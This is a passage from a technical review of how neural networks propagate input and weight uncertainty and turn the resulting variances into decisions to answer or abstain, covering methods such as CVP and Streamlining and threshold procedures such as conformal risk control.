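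## Passing weight uncertainty through a network

Computing a variance from input noise alone assumes that the trained weights are exact, although many other weight settings would fit the training data about as well. Those settings can give very different answers on an unfamiliar image, and the variance does not measure this disagreement because it is computed with only one of them.

Suppose one corner pixel is dark (value 0) in every training image of a digit. Its weight has no effect on the training errors, so the data do not determine it, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls it toward 0. The pixel then has no effect on the trained network's output, even when a letter lights it up or noise changes its value. A network with a large weight there, positive or negative, would classify digits equally well but respond strongly to the letter. A probability distribution over the weights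 includes both networks.

### Where the distribution comes from

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights $\theta$, usually a Gaussian centered on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give a posterior distribution, in which weights that fit the data well are more probable. To predict, the network averages over the posterior:

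$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

Neither formula is practical to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate the posterior, usually in one of these ways:

- Variational training gives each weight a Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to fit the data, with a penalty for moving away from the prior.
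- Dropout, left on at prediction time as well as in training, gives a spread of outputs.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network, and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely increases the loss.

The choice of posterior also affects how to predict from it. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argue that a common form of the Laplace approximation implicitly treats the network as linear in its weights. They show that predicting with this linearized network instead of the original largely fixes the method's tendency to underfit.

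Large-scale methods often store only a mean and a variance for each weight, because a full covariance matrix would be too large. The simplest way to predict is to set every weight to its mean and ignore the variances. Wieczorek and colleagues call the resulting network the mean network. Sampling and propagation both use the variances.

### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies inputs by weights, and now both can be uncertain. Take one product $wx$, where the weight has mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$, the input has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the two are independent. The mean of the product is $\mu_w\mu_x$. The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

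$$\mathbb{E}[(wx)^2] = (\mu_w^2 + \sigma_w^2)(\mu_x^2 + \sigma_x^2)$$

Subtracting the squared mean of the product, $\mu_w^2\mu_x^2$, leaves the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(wx) = \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2$$

The layer adds up many such products and a bias. If they are all independent, their variances add. The output means are simply what the layer computes from the mean weights, inputs and biases. For the variances, write $\mu$ for a list or table of means and $\Sigma$ for one of variances, and square each entry separately. The rule for the whole layer is then

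$$\Sigma_y = \mu_W^2\,\Sigma_x + \Sigma_W\,\mu_x^2 + \Sigma_W\,\Sigma_x + \Sigma_b$$

Each part of the variance has a different origin:

- $\mu_W^2\Sigma_x$ is uncertainty arriving from the previous layer. With fixed weights it is the only term, and the rule reduces to ordinary diagonal propagation.
- $\Sigma_W\mu_x^2$ is new uncertainty from this layer's own weights. It appears even if the input is exact, and an uncertain weight contributes to it only when its input is not zero.
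- $\Sigma_W\Sigma_x$ comes from the weight and the input varying together, and is small if both variances are small.
- $\Sigma_b$ comes from the bias and is the same for every input.

For example, suppose a unit is connected to a central pixel and the corner pixel. The central pixel has value 1. Its weight has mean 2 and a variance of only 0.01, because the training data determine it well. The corner weight has mean 0 and variance 0.5. Both pixels have noise with variance 0.01, and the bias has mean 0 and variance 0.01.

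| Term | Corner pixel dark (0) | Corner pixel lit (1) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_W^2\Sigma_x$ | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| $\Sigma_W\mu_x^2$ | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| $\Sigma_W\Sigma_x$ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| $\Sigma_b$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total variance | 0.065 | 0.565 |

The unit's mean output is 2 in both cases, and input noise alone would give a variance of 0.04 in both. With weight uncertainty included, lighting the corner pixel makes the variance almost nine times as large. A letter that lit only pixels with well-determined weights would not increase the variance this much.

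The independence assumption is harmless in the first layer. If the image is exact and the weights are independent, the rule gives the right variances, and the units are independent of each other because each has its own weights. In later layers the units share uncertain inputs, so ignoring correlations causes the same errors as it does for input noise. A new error also arises because the product of two Gaussians is not Gaussian. Kuang and Lin point out that their exact activation formulas are therefore no longer exact for a Bayesian network, even one with a single hidden layer.

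### Training with propagated uncertainty

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used this rule to learn the weight distributions in the first place. For each training example, their method passes means and variances forward, using the linear rule and moment matching at each ReLU. It then computes $Z$, the probability that the current weight distributions give to the right answer. For a weight with mean $m$ and variance $v$, backpropagation supplies two gradients of $\log Z$: $g_m$ with respect to the mean and $g_v$ with respect to the variance. The method then updates both numbers:

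$$m \mapsto m + v\,g_m, \qquad v \mapsto v - v^2\,(g_m^2 - 2g_v)$$

The variance acts as a step size, so uncertain weights move much further than well-determined ones. If a pixel is always dark, its weight has no effect on $Z$, so both of the weight's gradients are zero and its variance stays at its prior value. This is the behavior required for the corner pixel.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested the method on ten regression datasets with fully connected networks. Training larger networks this way is harder. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (Klein, Selker and colleagues, 2025) used the same linear and ReLU rules with a ResNet-18, and training with propagation from the start gave only 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It worked better to train the network by sampling, then switch to propagation and multiply all the weight variances by a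 single factor between 0.3 and 0.6.

On small embedded processors, one propagated pass was up to 3,900 times as fast as sampling. After some further training, the CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of house numbers a higher uncertainty than familiar images 95.9% of the time, against 89.2% for the sampled network. Klein and colleagues chose the scaling factor by how well it detected unfamiliar inputs, so some of that gain may come from tuning. On CINIC-10, a harder dataset of the same kind, propagation did worse than sampling, at 78.3% against 86.2%, and accuracy fell from 81% to 64%. Klein and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian may be too simple for the harder task.

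### Replacing dropout samples

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) replaces the sampling at prediction time and leaves training unchanged. If dropout sets a unit's output $a$ to zero with probability $p$, the variance of that output is $p(1-p)a^2$. The method propagates this variance from the dropout layer to the network's output. It keeps covariances in small networks, but in convolutional networks it propagates only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, with moment matching at each ReLU.

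Dropout is an odd source of weight uncertainty because the variance it implies depends on a weight's size, not on how well the data determine it. Switching off an input with probability $p$ is like giving its weight $w$ a variance of $p(1-p)w^2$. The corner weight has mean 0, so dropout would add no variance when the corner pixel lights up. Postels and colleagues rely on a different effect of dropout. Training with it penalizes noise in the output, so the network learns to compensate for the noise on familiar inputs, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones.

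One test of the method used a network that labels each pixel of a road scene as road, car, building and so on. When dropout was in the middle of the network, far from the output, propagation gave variances much smaller than those from 50 samples, with an average gap of 93.7% of the average sampled variance. Yet the share of mislabeled pixels rose with uncertainty in much the same way for both methods. Diagonal propagation did not preserve the scale of the sampled variances, but it apparently preserved most of their order, which abstention depends on.

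A second experiment used dropout just before the final layer and left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training classes. Average uncertainty rose most for those two classes, compared with a network trained on every class. This is encouraging, but a class average does not show how many pedestrian pixels an uncertainty threshold would flag.

### Attention, residual connections and normalization

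*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) extended propagation to transformers. The method, usually called Streamlining, accepts a Gaussian posterior from variational training or the Laplace approximation. It uses the linear rule for weights and local linearization for activations.

Attention is the hardest part. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and computes a query, a key and a value for each one. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much weight the second token's value gets in the first token's output. In matrix form,

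$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = A V, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The queries and keys depend on the same uncertain input, so their product is quadratic in it and the linear rule does not apply. The softmax then distorts the distribution further. Streamlining avoids both problems by computing $A$ from the means alone and treating it as exact. Only the values are uncertain, and their variances pass through as if $A$ were a fixed weight matrix:

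$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = (A \odot A)\,\Sigma_V$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The variance then omits uncertainty about which tokens are relevant, which could matter if an unfamiliar image makes the network attend to the wrong patches.

*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) carries uncertainty through the softmax by approximating its mean and variance with Taylor expansions. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), which places uncertainty on activations instead of weights, describes one version with uncertain attention weights and one with exact attention weights. When the attention weights are uncertain, variances multiply from layer to layer and can grow quickly in deep networks. Keeping covariances might limit this growth but would take too much memory, so the paper uses exact attention weights, which are also much faster.

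A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $h(x)$. Streamlining treats the two as independent and adds their variances, although $h(x)$ depends on $x$. If $h(x)$ equaled $x$, the true variance of the sum would be four times that of $x$, and if it equaled $-x$, the true variance would be zero. Adding the variances gives twice the variance of $x$ in both cases. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption potentially harmful.

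Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's units and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Streamlining computes the standard deviation from the mean activations and treats it as a constant.

Li and colleagues' last step is to multiply the output variance by a single factor chosen on validation data. They tested Streamlining with uncertain weights in the last few blocks of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for 50 samples from the same variational posterior. Accuracy was 97.5% with both. The method was less reliable on text. With GPT-2, an early language model, its accuracy at identifying whether two sentences were paraphrases was 41.6%, compared with 66.5% for sampling.

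### Why one scaling factor rarely helps abstention

Good calibration does not imply good abstention. Suppose a network predicts variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for three images, and the true variances are four times as large. Multiplying by 4 corrects the predictions, but the system still refuses the third image first. At any given coverage, it answers the same images as before and makes the same errors.

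In the NLVR2 benchmark, a network decides whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. Wieczorek and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, to the mean network. Its calibration error fell from 5.9% to 1.2%, but it could still answer only 8.5% of the questions if at most 0.5% of its answers were to be wrong. With two possible answers, dividing the logits by a constant cannot change how the questions rank by confidence.

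They say this is why Streamlining improves calibration but not selective prediction. On NLVR2, Streamlining had a calibration error of 1.4% but answered only 8.2% of the questions at the same error rate.

The argument is exact if the uncertainty score is the variance itself, but only approximate if the score is one minus the highest probability after averaging over uncertain logits, because that probability depends on both the mean and the variance. For example, one yes-or-no question might have a logit gap with mean 2 and variance 0.1, and another a gap with mean 3 and variance 0.8. The averaged probabilities are about 88% and 93%, so the second answer has the higher confidence score. Multiplying both variances by 10 changes the probabilities to about 84% and 81%, which reverses the order. A global factor can therefore change the order, but it seldom helped much in Wieczorek and colleagues'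 tests.

### How CVP changes the order

Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), Wieczorek and colleagues' method, keeps Streamlining's rules for attention and residual connections but handles activations, normalization and calibration differently.

For activations, CVP uses moment matching instead of linearization, with formulas for the ReLU and GELU and close approximations for the sigmoid and tanh. With moment matching, the output mean depends on the input variance, so two images with the same mean activations but different variances can get different answers. With linearization, the means equal the mean network's at every layer through the logits.

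For layer normalization, CVP replaces the squared standard deviation across units with its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] = s^2(\mu_x) + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)\bar{\Sigma}_x$$

Here $s^2(\mu_x)$ is the variance across the $D$ units' means, and $\bar{\Sigma}_x$ is the average of their individual variances. Suppose a layer has 768 units, half with mean 1 and half with mean −1, and each has variance 3. The spread of the means is $s^2(\mu_x) = 1$, and the expected spread is about 4. Normalizing with the spread of the means leaves a unit's mean at 1 and its variance at about 3, so its average square is about 4. This is impossible because normalization forces the average square across units to be 1 before the learned scale and shift. Normalizing with the expected spread gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the average square is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

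CVP also has a separate scaling factor before each activation function and normalization layer, and another for the logits. It fits these factors to give held-out answers high probability, with all other parameters frozen. Separate factors can change the order in which inputs are refused, even when the score is just a variance. Suppose image A has a variance of 4 from early layers and 1 from late ones, and image B has 1 and 3. Without scaling, A has the higher total, 5 against 4. If the early variances are four times too large, the corrected totals are 2 for A and 3.25 for B, so B should be refused first.

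The fitted factor for the logits exceeded 100 on NLVR2 and was below 0.1 in one test on questions about photographs. The raw variance was evidently poorly scaled in these tests, and much of CVP's calibration comes from the fitting.

| Method | Activations | Attention | Residual connections | Layer normalization | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Moment matching | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |
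| Dropout propagation | Linearization or moment matching | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| Streamlining | Linearization | Exact attention weights | Independent | Spread of the means | One factor |
| CVP | Moment matching | Exact attention weights | Independent | Expected spread | Factors for key layers |

### Results for CVP

Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP on six combinations of network and dataset. All the networks were trained variationally with IVON, an optimizer that learns a variance for each weight while using nearly the same training resources as a standard one. The table gives coverage at 0.5% risk, the largest percentage of inputs a system can answer while keeping its error rate on those inputs at or below 0.5%.

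| Test | Mean network | Streamlining | Four samples | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 39.2 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 16.8 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs), BEiT-3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 10.8 |

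CVP had the highest coverage in every row and took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass. Its lead over four samples was mostly too small to be certain. On NLVR2, for instance, coverage was 14.6% for CVP and 14.0% for four samples, each with a standard error of 2.6 points. The safer conclusion is that CVP matched four samples in less time. Its advantage was clearer on AURC, which summarizes error rates over all levels of coverage, with lower values being better. On CIFAR-100, CVP scored 2.16 and four samples scored 2.32, with standard errors of 0.03.

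On ImageNet, temperature scaling of the mean network gave a coverage of 10.2% with one ordinary pass, only 0.6 points below CVP.

Part of CVP's improvement comes from more accurate predictions rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Moment matching changes the predictions too, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.2% to 88.1%. Li and colleagues found the opposite on small image datasets. With a Laplace posterior, moment matching had 94.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.6% for linearization, and a calibration error of 50%, compared with 3%.

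Wieczorek and colleagues' tests with parts of CVP removed suggest an explanation. The table averages all six benchmarks.

| Version | Coverage at 0.5% risk | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CVP | 19.1 | 6.20 |
| CVP with linearized activations | 17.4 | 6.29 |
| CVP with Streamlining's normalization rule | 16.3 | 6.34 |
| CVP with a single scaling factor | 16.6 | 6.48 |
| Streamlining | 15.4 | 6.39 |
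| Streamlining with a factor for each key layer | 15.6 | 6.35 |

With a single factor, CVP's AURC is slightly worse than Streamlining's. In moment matching, errors in the variance can spread to the means, so it probably needs the separate factors to limit those errors. The separate factors do little for Streamlining, where the variance cannot affect the means before the output.

All of these tests are in-distribution, using held-out examples from the datasets the networks were trained on. Wieczorek and colleagues leave OOD detection and text generation to future work. They also tested only posteriors from IVON, so the results may not carry over to the Laplace approximation or dropout.

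### An exact distribution for one layer

CVP and Streamlining reduce each layer's output to a mean and a variance. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) instead compute the whole distribution for a single layer of ReLU units with uncertain weights. The layer's input has no uncertainty, and neither do the weights $V_u$ and bias $c$ that combine the units into an output $\eta$.

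The characteristic function of a random quantity $X$ is $\varphi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent quantities it is the product of their characteristic functions. The units in this layer are independent because the input is exact and each unit has its own weights. The output therefore has the characteristic function

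$$\varphi_\eta(t) = e^{itc}\prod_u \varphi_{\mathrm{ReLU}(z_u)}(V_u t)$$

where $z_u$ is the input to unit $u$'s ReLU. For Gaussian weights, each factor has an explicit formula that includes the spike at zero, which a Gaussian approximation would smooth away. An inverse Fourier transform then gives the probability of any output. Training often doesn't need this last step, because for several common kinds of data the objective depends only on a few values of $\varphi_\eta$ and its derivatives.

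The difference is greatest where data are scarce. Thompson and colleagues trained a small network on 30 points from a noisy sine curve, with a gap where they removed the training inputs. Outside the gap, their method and two moment-matching methods agreed with 100,000 samples from the same network. Inside the gap, only their method agreed with the samples, and the other two gave distributions that were too narrow.

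The propagation method also matters for rare, large outcomes. Thompson and colleagues predicted the size of French car insurance claims with a layer of 16 uncertain units. For a high-risk driver, moment matching and sampling with 1,000 draws both underestimated the fitted model's probability of a claim above €80,000 by a factor of about $10^8$. Sampling agreed with the characteristic-function layer only after $10^{11}$ draws. This comparison doesn't measure how often such claims occur, but the trained models also differed on real data. On the largest 0.1% of held-out claims, Thompson and colleagues' model had a log-likelihood at least 40 higher per claim than every other method.

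For image classification, they trained the layer on features from a fixed network. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 3.14%, compared with 4.84% for the next best method, which uses sampling. On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.45%, about the same as an ordinary layer's 2.50% and worse than moment matching's 1.44%. They did not measure selective prediction, and better calibration does not necessarily make a model better at choosing which inputs to refuse.

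The method is exact for only one layer. With several consecutive uncertain layers, the units would be correlated and the product formula would no longer hold. Thompson and colleagues call this inability to capture correlations the method's greatest limitation and consider overcoming it crucial for measuring uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs.

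## Turning the variance into a decision to answer or abstain

In regression, a system can use the variance itself as the uncertainty score and compare it with its threshold. In classification, the score also has to reflect how far the best class leads the others.

### Regression

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the standard rule for regression, which is to answer if the expected squared error at the input, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(x))^2 \mid X=x]$, is below a threshold. A propagated variance estimates only the part of this error that comes from noise in the input or uncertainty in the weights. It does not include noise in the recorded answers or mistakes that the network makes consistently.

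Under linearization, if every input value has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $\sigma^2\,\lVert J(x)\rVert^2$, where $\lVert J(x)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Changing $\sigma$ multiplies every score by the same factor, so the choice of $\sigma$ doesn't affect which inputs the system answers at a given coverage.

The choice of $\sigma^2$ does matter if the threshold has a fixed meaning, such as refusing to report any heart volume with a standard deviation above 10 milliliters. It also matters if the score includes a second source of variance. Petersen and colleagues combine their method with a network that predicts the noise in the answers, and add the two variances. Suppose scan A has a squared gradient length of 4 and a predicted noise variance of 1, and scan B has 1 and 3. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the totals are 1.4 for A and 3.1 for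 B, so B is less certain. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, they are 5 and 4, so A is less certain.

### Classification

Suppose the gap between the two highest logits is 0.2 for one image and 6 for another, and noise gives both gaps a variance of 1. If the noise is Gaussian, it reverses the order of the two classes in about 42% of runs for the first image and almost never for the second. A score based on the variance alone would be the same for both images.

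A better score is the probability that the top class still has the highest logit after the noise is added. Petersen and colleagues know of no closed formula for this probability under Gaussian noise when there are more than two classes. If independent noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, is added to each logit instead, the softmax probability of a class is exactly the probability that its logit comes out highest. Softmax therefore assumes the same amount of noise for every image, while propagation estimates the amount for each one.

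Petersen and colleagues avoid the many-class problem by comparing two classes at a time. Let classes $a$ and $b$ have mean logits $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. For Gaussian noise, the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a > b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\sigma_{ab}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. For Cauchy noise with medians $x_a$ and $x_b$ and scales $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, it is

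$$P(a > b) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x_a-x_b}{\gamma_a+\gamma_b}\right)$$

The table gives both probabilities for a gap of 2. The spread is $s$ for Gaussian noise and $\gamma_a+\gamma_b$ for Cauchy noise.

| Spread | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.852 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.648 |

The Cauchy probabilities are closer to one half because very large disturbances are more common.

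The Gaussian formula accounts for noise that moves both logits together, but the Cauchy formula does not. If a noisy pixel raises both logits equally, it doesn't change their difference, but it still adds to $\gamma_a+\gamma_b$. The sum can therefore overstate the spread of the difference but never understate it.

When there are many classes, Petersen and colleagues give each image one score by computing an entropy from the pairwise probabilities. The entropy is higher when the prediction is spread over more classes.

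Evidence from chemistry also suggests that the score should measure uncertainty about the decision itself. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict 4,096 yes-or-no features of a molecule from its mass spectrum. Software then identifies the molecule by picking the database candidate most similar to the prediction. On a scale where 0 is perfect abstention and 1 is random, abstaining based on uncertainty about the features scored 0.92, while abstaining based on uncertainty about the choice of candidate scored 0.35. A network can be sure of the features even when the choice between two similar candidates is wrong.

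### What the pairwise score measures

The Gaussian pairwise score has a simple geometric meaning. Let $g(x) = f_a(x) - f_b(x)$ be the gap between two logits, with $a$ ahead. The boundary between the classes is the set of inputs where $g$ is zero. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, linearization gives the gap a standard deviation of

$$s = \sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert$$

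To first order, changing the image by $\delta$ changes the gap by $\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta$. The shortest change that closes the gap points directly against the gradient, and its length is

$$d = \frac{g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}$$

Dividing the gap by its standard deviation then gives

$$\frac{g(x)}{s} = \frac{d}{\sigma}, \qquad P(a>b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

The score is therefore the approximate distance from the image to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For example, let $\sigma$ be 0.1. An image with a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 20 is 0.1 from the boundary, which is one standard deviation, so the probability is 0.84. An image with a larger gap of 4 but a gradient of length 80 is only 0.05 from the boundary, so its probability is lower, at 0.69.

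With two classes, $\sigma$ again does not change any ranking, because it divides every distance by the same number. With more classes, it can change the ranking, because the entropy combines several distances nonlinearly.

Cauchy noise leads to a different distance. If the scale is computed from the gradient of the gap, the score depends on $g(x)/\sum_j |\partial g/\partial x_j|$. To first order, this is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which changing every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can reach the boundary. Petersen and colleagues' formula sums the scales instead, which gives an equal or smaller value.

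The pairwise score measures the distance to a boundary, so it is suited to ambiguity rejection, not novelty rejection. It can be used to reject a letter that falls between two digits, but a letter far from every boundary gets a low uncertainty score.

### Training with the pairwise loss

Petersen and colleagues also use the pairwise probabilities to train networks. For each training image, the loss compares the right class with every wrong class, using the probability that the right class wins, and averages the results. The network can reduce this loss by widening the gap or making it less sensitive to noise, and both move the boundary away from the training image.

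This applies to images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network scores another class above the correct one, a larger variance raises the correct class's chance of scoring highest, so it lowers the loss. Regression has a similar balance. Its usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for an error $e$ and a predicted variance $v$ is $\frac{1}{2}\log v + e^2/(2v)$ plus a constant. This is lowest at $v = e^2$, so training lowers the variance only where the errors are small.

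There is some evidence that the boundaries do move. Petersen and colleagues attacked digit classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. Under attack, a network trained with the ordinary softmax loss classified 14% of the test digits correctly, compared with 85% for one trained with the Gaussian pairwise loss and covariances.

Abstention also requires the variance to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Petersen and colleagues argue that training minimizes the variance on the observed data, while the variance elsewhere "tends to be larger". A one-dimensional example shows why this might happen. Suppose the gap must be 2 at $x=0$ and −2 at $x=1$. If the function is flat at both points after training, it must be steep somewhere between them, and inputs there have high variance.

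This reasoning covers only inputs that lie between classes. Beyond $x=1$, the function could stay constant at −2, which would make its linearized variance zero. The loss includes no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't require high variance on them. The same weights process both digits and letters, so training that makes the network less sensitive on digits may make it less sensitive on letters too. In Petersen and colleagues' test on digits and letters, however, the training improved abstention slightly.

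### Thresholds from scores on known data

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to decide what share of familiar inputs the system should answer. To answer 95% of them, a developer computes the scores of 1,000 held-out images and sets the threshold at the 950th lowest. The images need no labels, but they should be held out because scores on the training set can be misleadingly low. This method controls coverage on similar data but not the error rate, and it doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs will score below the threshold.

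Carannante, Dera and colleagues, in *Self-Assessment and Robust Anomaly Detection with Bayesian Deep Learning*, set thresholds from averages instead. They used Bayesian convolutional networks that propagate weight uncertainty during both training and prediction. One version linearizes the activation functions. The other two pass a set of samples through each activation function and compute the mean and covariance of the results. In all three, the score is the output variance of the predicted class, and it does not include the gap between that class and the others.

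They tried two thresholds:

- The static threshold is the average variance of the clean test images that the network classifies correctly.
- For the statistical threshold, they add increasing amounts of noise or adversarial changes to the test images. A statistical test compares the variances at each level with those of the clean images, and the threshold is the average variance at which the increase becomes significant at the 99% level.

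For the linearized network trained on handwritten digits, the static threshold was 5.5 and the statistical one 10.2. The networks were then tested on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and rotation. The table gives the share of misclassified images that the thresholds flagged and the share of correctly classified images they flagged by mistake.

| Network | Digits: errors flagged | Digits: false flags | CIFAR-10: errors flagged | CIFAR-10: false flags |
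|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation, linearized | 82% | 25% | 90% | 31% |
| Propagation, chosen samples | 84% | 23% | 90% | 32% |
| Propagation, random samples | 84% | 23% | 84% | 32% |
| Dropout, 20 runs | 40% | 34% | 51% | 46% |

Propagation flagged far more errors than dropout and fewer correct predictions, but it still flagged many correct ones. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and the threshold flags 82% of the errors and 25% of the correct predictions. The system then answers 693 images and gets 18 wrong. Its error rate falls from 10% to 2.6%, but it abstains on 225 images that it would have classified correctly.

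Carannante and colleagues also tested their networks on unfamiliar classes. The linearized digit network had an average variance of 164 on photographs of clothing, about 30 times its static threshold. The ratio for dropout was about 29, so these averages do not show that propagation is better at this task. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the ratios were 7.5 for linearized propagation and 2 for dropout.

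Neither threshold has a target for coverage or errors. The statistical one also depends on the number of test images, because a larger sample makes a smaller increase significant. Both thresholds came from test data, so fairly estimating the false-flag rate on clean images would require a separate set.

### Thresholds from a target error rate

With labelled data, a developer can choose the threshold from a target error rate, most obviously by taking the loosest threshold that meets the target on held-out data. Jürgens and colleagues warn that the error rate on new data can then exceed the target, because the held-out sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance.

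Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for luck by using an upper confidence limit instead of the observed error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ calibration inputs and $k$ of those answers are wrong. The upper limit $b$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If there are no errors in 1,000 accepted inputs, only the first term remains. At 95% confidence, this gives

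$$(1-b)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad b = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If there are no errors in 1,000 accepted inputs, the true error rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of accepted inputs, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers. With 10 errors in 1,000, the observed rate is 1% and the upper limit is about 1.7%.

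This limit is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. Trying several and keeping the best gives luck more chances, so the procedure makes each limit stricter:

1. Sort the $m$ labelled inputs by score.
2. Pick the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, and compute $b$ with $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try, which is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
3. If $b$ is below the target, try a looser threshold next. Otherwise, try a stricter one.

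With 5,000 labelled inputs, the search tries 13 thresholds. Allowing for all 13 at 95% overall confidence raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.3% to 0.55% for a threshold that accepts 1,000 inputs with no errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv used 99.9% confidence, which would raise the limit to 0.94%. They could still guarantee an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

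The procedure works with any score, but with a poor score or a weak network it can answer few inputs. Jürgens and colleagues' networks ranked the right molecule first for only about 13% of the spectra, so the procedure could guarantee low error rates for only a small share of the spectra.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control also uses labelled calibration data, but it controls a different quantity. Count an input as a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Loosening the threshold can only increase the number of losses. With $n$ calibration inputs and a target $\alpha$, the method chooses the loosest threshold $\tau$ for which

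$$\frac{\text{wrong answers at } \tau + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

We add 1 to count the next input as a wrong answer, since its label is unknown. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold may allow up to 9 wrong answers on those inputs. The probability that the system answers the next input wrongly is then at most 1%.

This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in two ways. It holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may give a threshold with a higher risk. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, answered or not. If the system answers 10% of its inputs, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of its answers to be wrong.

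Both methods assume that the calibration and deployment inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the combined sequence would not change its probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but digits followed by letters are not. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of digits, with an error rate of at most 0.3% on those it accepts, and also accepts 10% of letters. In a stream of half digits and half letters, up to 9.8% of the answers will be wrong. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for some shifts if the developer can estimate how the inputs have changed.

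### Renewing a guarantee after a shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to such guarantees after a shift and what it takes to renew one. The experiments use language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to sort customer requests. A small model provides the uncertainty score by predicting errors from signals such as the highest probability, its margin over the next option and the number of options.

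Learn-then-Test sets thresholds using the same upper limit as Geifman and El-Yaniv, but it tries them in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, it does not need to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds.

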